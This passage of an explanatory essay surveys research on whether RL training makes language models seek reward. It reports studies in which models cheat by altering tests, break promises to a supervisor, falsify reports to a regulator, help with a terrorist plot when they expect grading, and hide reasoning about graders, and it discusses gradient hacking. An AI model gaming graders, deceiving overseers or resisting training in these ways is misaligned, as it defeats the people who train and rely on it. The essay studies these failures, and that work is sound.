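Here π is the fraction of attempts that show the behaviour, and L is its log-odds, ln(π/(1 − π)). The advantage g is how far the behaviour's rewards exceed those of the alternatives, and κη is a constant that reflects the speed of learning. The product π(1 − π) is 0.25 for a behaviour found in half of attempts and 0.0099 for one found in 1%, so with the same advantage, the rarer behaviour's log-odds grow about 25 times more slowly. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* similarly describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics in this kind of training.

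If successful behaviours become more common in this way, training might lock a model into whatever it already does. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tests this with a game in which a key usually worked, but the evidence sometimes favoured switching to a hammer. In all six set-ups, training moved agents toward the better choice in each situation, even though most rewarded games involved the key and so might have made them slower to switch. The habit system in Miller's model, by contrast, strengthens every action the learner takes, regardless of its outcome.

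Training strengthened the familiar choice when the examples the agents first learned from hardly ever showed a switch. But when one decision in 23 in those examples was a switch, nine of ten runs with one type of set-up learned to switch. In one run, the agent never tried the hammer under one of the game's rules during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching under that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Learning from other situations must have carried over, so an action can become more likely in a situation where the agent has never tried it, which ordinary habits can't explain.

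### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* uses this carry-over between situations to argue that varied training favours reward-seeking. In the essay's mathematical model, a system attempts each task either by reasoning about how to get reward or by using a skill specific to that task. Both methods improve with practice and can eventually earn full reward. Whichever method currently earns more becomes more common and so gets more practice.

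With one training task, reasoning about reward can displace task-specific skills if it is more successful at first or improves much faster. With many tasks, it can also displace them by transferring better. Suppose that practicing reasoning about reward on one task improves it on every other task by 20% as much, while task-specific skills do not transfer at all. With one task, both improve at a rate of 1. With 11 tasks trained together, reasoning about reward improves at a rate of 1 + 10 × 0.2 = 3 on each task, while each specific skill still improves at a rate of 1. In the essay's simulations, the rarer reasoning about reward was at the start, the more varied the training had to be before it took over.

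The model makes the strong assumptions that transfer between tasks adds up linearly and that getting better at a task does not help the system when it reasons about reward. One commenter objects that it also leaves out the training needed to acquire skills. If reasoning about reward works only when the system already has the skill for the task, training might just develop that skill further. A general method also need not involve reward. Arithmetic, for example, is useful in many tasks, but being able to add does not make a system a reward-seeker.

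A more formal theory leads to a similar prediction. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a way to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they check it in several training set-ups. They predict that more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, even if the total amount of computing stays the same. To see why this might happen, suppose a company has enough computing for 10,000 attempts. If it divides them among 10 tasks, the model gets 1,000 attempts at each, enough to learn many tricks that work only on that task. If it divides them among 1,000 tasks, the model gets only 10 attempts at each, but can still practise a general strategy in all 10,000. Seeking reward is one such strategy and checking one's work is another, so we can't tell from this prediction alone which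 a model will learn.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that writes good code to help its users behaves like one that writes good code to please its grader, as long as the users and the grader want the same thing. To tell these motives apart, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models false beliefs about what users and graders wanted (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). The false beliefs concerned points of style that do not affect whether a program works, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks.

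The researchers trained one copy of a model to predict the text of about 9,000 invented documents, including news articles, memos and style guides. In these documents, for example, the grader preferred single quotation marks and users preferred double ones. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents never showed an AI acting on these preferences, so the copies had no example to imitate, and neither copy received any reward for using either style. If each copy then tended to write in the style that its grader supposedly preferred, it was giving the grader more weight than the users.

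Both preferences had to appear in the documents because models otherwise filled in the missing one. In an early experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned only that European law favoured a certain style. It concluded that the leadership must agree with the law, and adopted the style. The researchers also kept the preferences out of the task instructions, because a model might recognise this as a test and choose the users' style to get a better score.

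The team first checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model. They trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. But on three other sets of tasks, it suggested that the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this mainly to weak training of that version.

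They then studied four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of three points of style, six pairings of authorities and two directions of preference. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European law.

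Across 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other three authorities. When two of those other authorities conflicted, behaviour changed comparatively little between versions, so the later versions were not simply more responsive to anything they had read. The trend was strong on the short programming problems, but the evidence was mixed on two of the other main sets of tasks.

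The team next tested whether beliefs about the grader affect honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, which forced it to choose between keeping that promise and completing a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
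|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Højmark and colleagues generally compare rates in log-odds, because a behaviour that is very common or very rare cannot move much in percentage terms. The gap on that scale is about 4.2 for the late version (ln(0.87/0.13) − ln(0.09/0.91)) and about 0.75 for the early one. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, produced a similar pattern.

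The late version broke promises at about the same rate before and after it learned from the documents that the grader rewarded finishing. It became much more honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. This suggests that the late version could behave well, but that whether it did depended on what it thought would score well.

The team also tested models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks where they could succeed by altering the tests. On one point of style, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. In Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. The invented documents never mentioned altering tests, so the coding training had apparently taught these models something broader than one way of cheating.

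This is the best evidence so far that training can increase reward-seeking, but the trend over time comes from a single run of one model family. Most of the tasks were short, and models did not always recall what they had learned from the documents. Training on the documents might also have changed the copies in other ways. Small differences between the documents could have made one authority more persuasive than another, but this would not explain why later versions responded more to the grader.

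The experiment comes close to the route test because the late version acted differently when the apparent route to reward changed, before it had received any reward for doing so. The researchers compared two newly trained copies rather than watching one model adapt. This limitation matters less because the extra training supplied information about the route rather than reinforcement for taking it.

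The models pursued the grader's approval, but not necessarily their own reinforcement. Højmark and colleagues point out that their method cannot show whether a model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The models also never had to choose between reward and lasting influence, so the experiment cannot distinguish a model that seeks reward from one that seeks influence.

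### How general is the aim?

A reward-seeking model may pursue reward only when it expects to be graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude, nicknamed Hacker Opus, on faulty tasks that encouraged cheating. Hacker Opus went on to cheat on many other tests. But when nothing suggested grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model and refused to help with a terrorist plot. It agreed to such requests only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

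Paul Christiano (2026), who helped invent the standard method for training chatbots on human judgements, argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that current training produces models that want high scores, and that penalising cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. But the newest models cheat much less on some tests. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from the company Gray Swan in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios, compared with 4.1% for each of two recent Claude models and over 10% for models from several other companies.

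These figures measure cheating, which is different from seeking reward. A model that had learned a few tricks might cheat without thinking about reward, and a reward-seeker would behave honestly if it expected the grader to reward honesty. Low rates of cheating are therefore encouraging about how models behave, but they are weak evidence about what the models are aiming for.

The human urges discussed so far are usually much narrower than reward-seeking in AI systems. A nail-biter does not start grinding their teeth after learning that a grader would approve. A closer parallel to the late version of o3 is a student who writes whatever the examiner seems to like and changes style when a new examiner takes over. The student wants a good mark and knows how to get one, so their behavior can be explained without a sub-agent.

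### When people and models learn

The parallel with people also depends on when learning happens. *Two notions of a goal* compares people with a model that a company stops training before deployment. The model keeps acting toward the goals it has, but its experience no longer changes them, while people learn and act at the same time. According to the essay, people are also born with very few specific goals (suckling is an exception), so most of what they want must come from feedback during their lives.

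Repetition can keep changing a person's habits, whereas a reward-seeking model that has stopped learning may still seek approval that can no longer strengthen anything in it, just as a person can still want praise from a parent who has died. The fact that approval no longer affects learning would matter more to a system that wanted to be strengthened.

Models and people also differ in what they know about their own training. A model's grader is a program that the model can read about and sometimes inspect. Højmark and colleagues found that some versions of o3 reasoned openly about their graders in 30–32% of transcripts on tasks designed to tempt the models. People have no comparable access to the dopamine signals that train them. They usually want the cake or the relief, and can learn from these signals without knowing that they exist.

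People can still find out what rewards them, and Turner used this to support his argument. Most people know that certain drugs would be intensely rewarding, yet they avoid them, partly because they do not want to become someone who cares about little else. Turner allowed that some people value reward for its own sake. A drug user who plans the day around the next dose is seeking a reward whose effects they know well, without necessarily wanting the craving to get stronger.

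### Could part of a network seek its own strengthening?

All the experiments above measured the behaviour of whole models. Standard training adjusts the entire network using one score, so its parts do not have separate rewards, unlike the thirst and hunger learners in modular designs. Training would tend to weaken a part that gained influence by lowering that score.

Training might still favour something like a sub-agent. If a trainer reinforced each action separately, a network might develop the selfish motives that Mallen describes. But the same network would produce every action, so its "agents" would take control one after another, as Ainslie's interests do, rather than work side by side as separate parts. A motive could also spread by being reinforced when another part succeeded, although this would not require the motive to have any aim.

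In 2019, Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described a more active possibility that he called gradient hacking. A part of a network might check whether training had weakened its goal and, if so, make the whole system fail, so that restoring the goal would improve the training score. Such a part would protect its own reinforcement, as a supposed sub-agent behind a bad habit would. But the learning rule can also improve the score by weakening the check that causes the failure. To survive, the part would need to ensure that, at every small step of training, removing it would lead to a worse score than leaving it alone.

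*Re-biologizing RL* (2025) compares learning with immunity and suggests that brains might also select among their own parts. The immune system generates a huge variety of antibodies partly at random, and selecting among them lets the body respond to substances that neither the individual nor its ancestors ever encountered. Gerald Edelman, who helped develop this theory of immunity, proposed that the nervous system learns by a similar kind of selection. If so, parts of a brain would compete during a person's lifetime, but, like genes, they could be selected without aiming to be.

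Researchers have begun to look for reward-seeking inside models as well as in their behaviour. Højmark and colleagues describe work by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5, in which the model increasingly reasoned about graders over training without showing that reasoning in its written output. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. But the whole model can use that representation, and the experiment gives no reason to think that the representation has a goal of its own.
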